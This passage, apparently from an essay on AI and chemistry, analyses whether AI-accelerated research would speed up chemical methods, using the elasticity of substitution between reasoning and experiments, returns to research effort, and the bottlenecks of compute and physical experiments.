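where R is the amount of reasoning and E is the amount of experiments. The table keeps E fixed and shows how much output grows as reasoning increases. (At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of R × E.)

| Increase in reasoning | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
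| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 2.00 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

If σ is 0.5, output can at most double, however much reasoning AI supplies, whereas if σ is 2, the shortage of experiments slows progress but never stops it. Much of the disagreement between the forecasts is about the value of σ. Teslo and Blekhman describe research in which σ is low. Amodei agrees that σ is low at first, but expects it to rise as AI invents ways to learn more from each experiment.

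AI research is limited by the computing power needed to test ideas. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether this limit would prevent software improvements alone from causing explosive progress. The limited data suggest it would if researchers need ever larger experiments to keep up with the largest models. Computing power would be less of a limit if small experiments remain a good guide to what works in large models. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, which sets a minimum time for each round of improvement unless researchers keep improving an existing model.

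### From software to chemistry

Estimates from AI research may not apply to chemistry. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and soon see whether the result is better. Chan and colleagues contrast this with fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world can be slower, noisier and more expensive. Chemistry includes both kinds of work. Speeding up a coupled cluster program is much like AI research, but making a new alloy is closer to biology.

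AI could also get better at AI research without improving as much at chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training more efficient, from the broad abilities that matter for the rest of the economy. If AI rapidly sped up its own development but mainly improved in the narrow abilities, chemists would get less help from it than they might expect from the pace of progress.

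Chemistry also has no single efficiency to measure. For local coupled cluster, chemists could estimate r by tracking how much computation it takes to calculate the same energy. A better exchange-correlation functional gives more accurate answers for about the same computation, which is a different kind of progress. For the Poisson equation on a fixed grid, r is close to zero.

The value of r would still matter for chemistry, even though better chemistry programs don't produce more AI researchers. Suppose that AI permanently raised the effort spent on some class of chemical methods to 1,000 times what it would have been. In the Jones model, efficiency would eventually be higher by a factor of 1,000^r, which is about 32 if r is 0.5 and about 32,000 if r is 1.5. The gain would take time and could stop early if the methods reached their intrinsic limits.

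The elasticity of substitution also varies between chemical problems. Better methods and more computation can replace many measurements of reaction energies, so σ may be high there, but reasoning cannot replace measuring the impurities in a particular lump of silicon. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that surpasses humans at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for specialized materials and regulation all take time.
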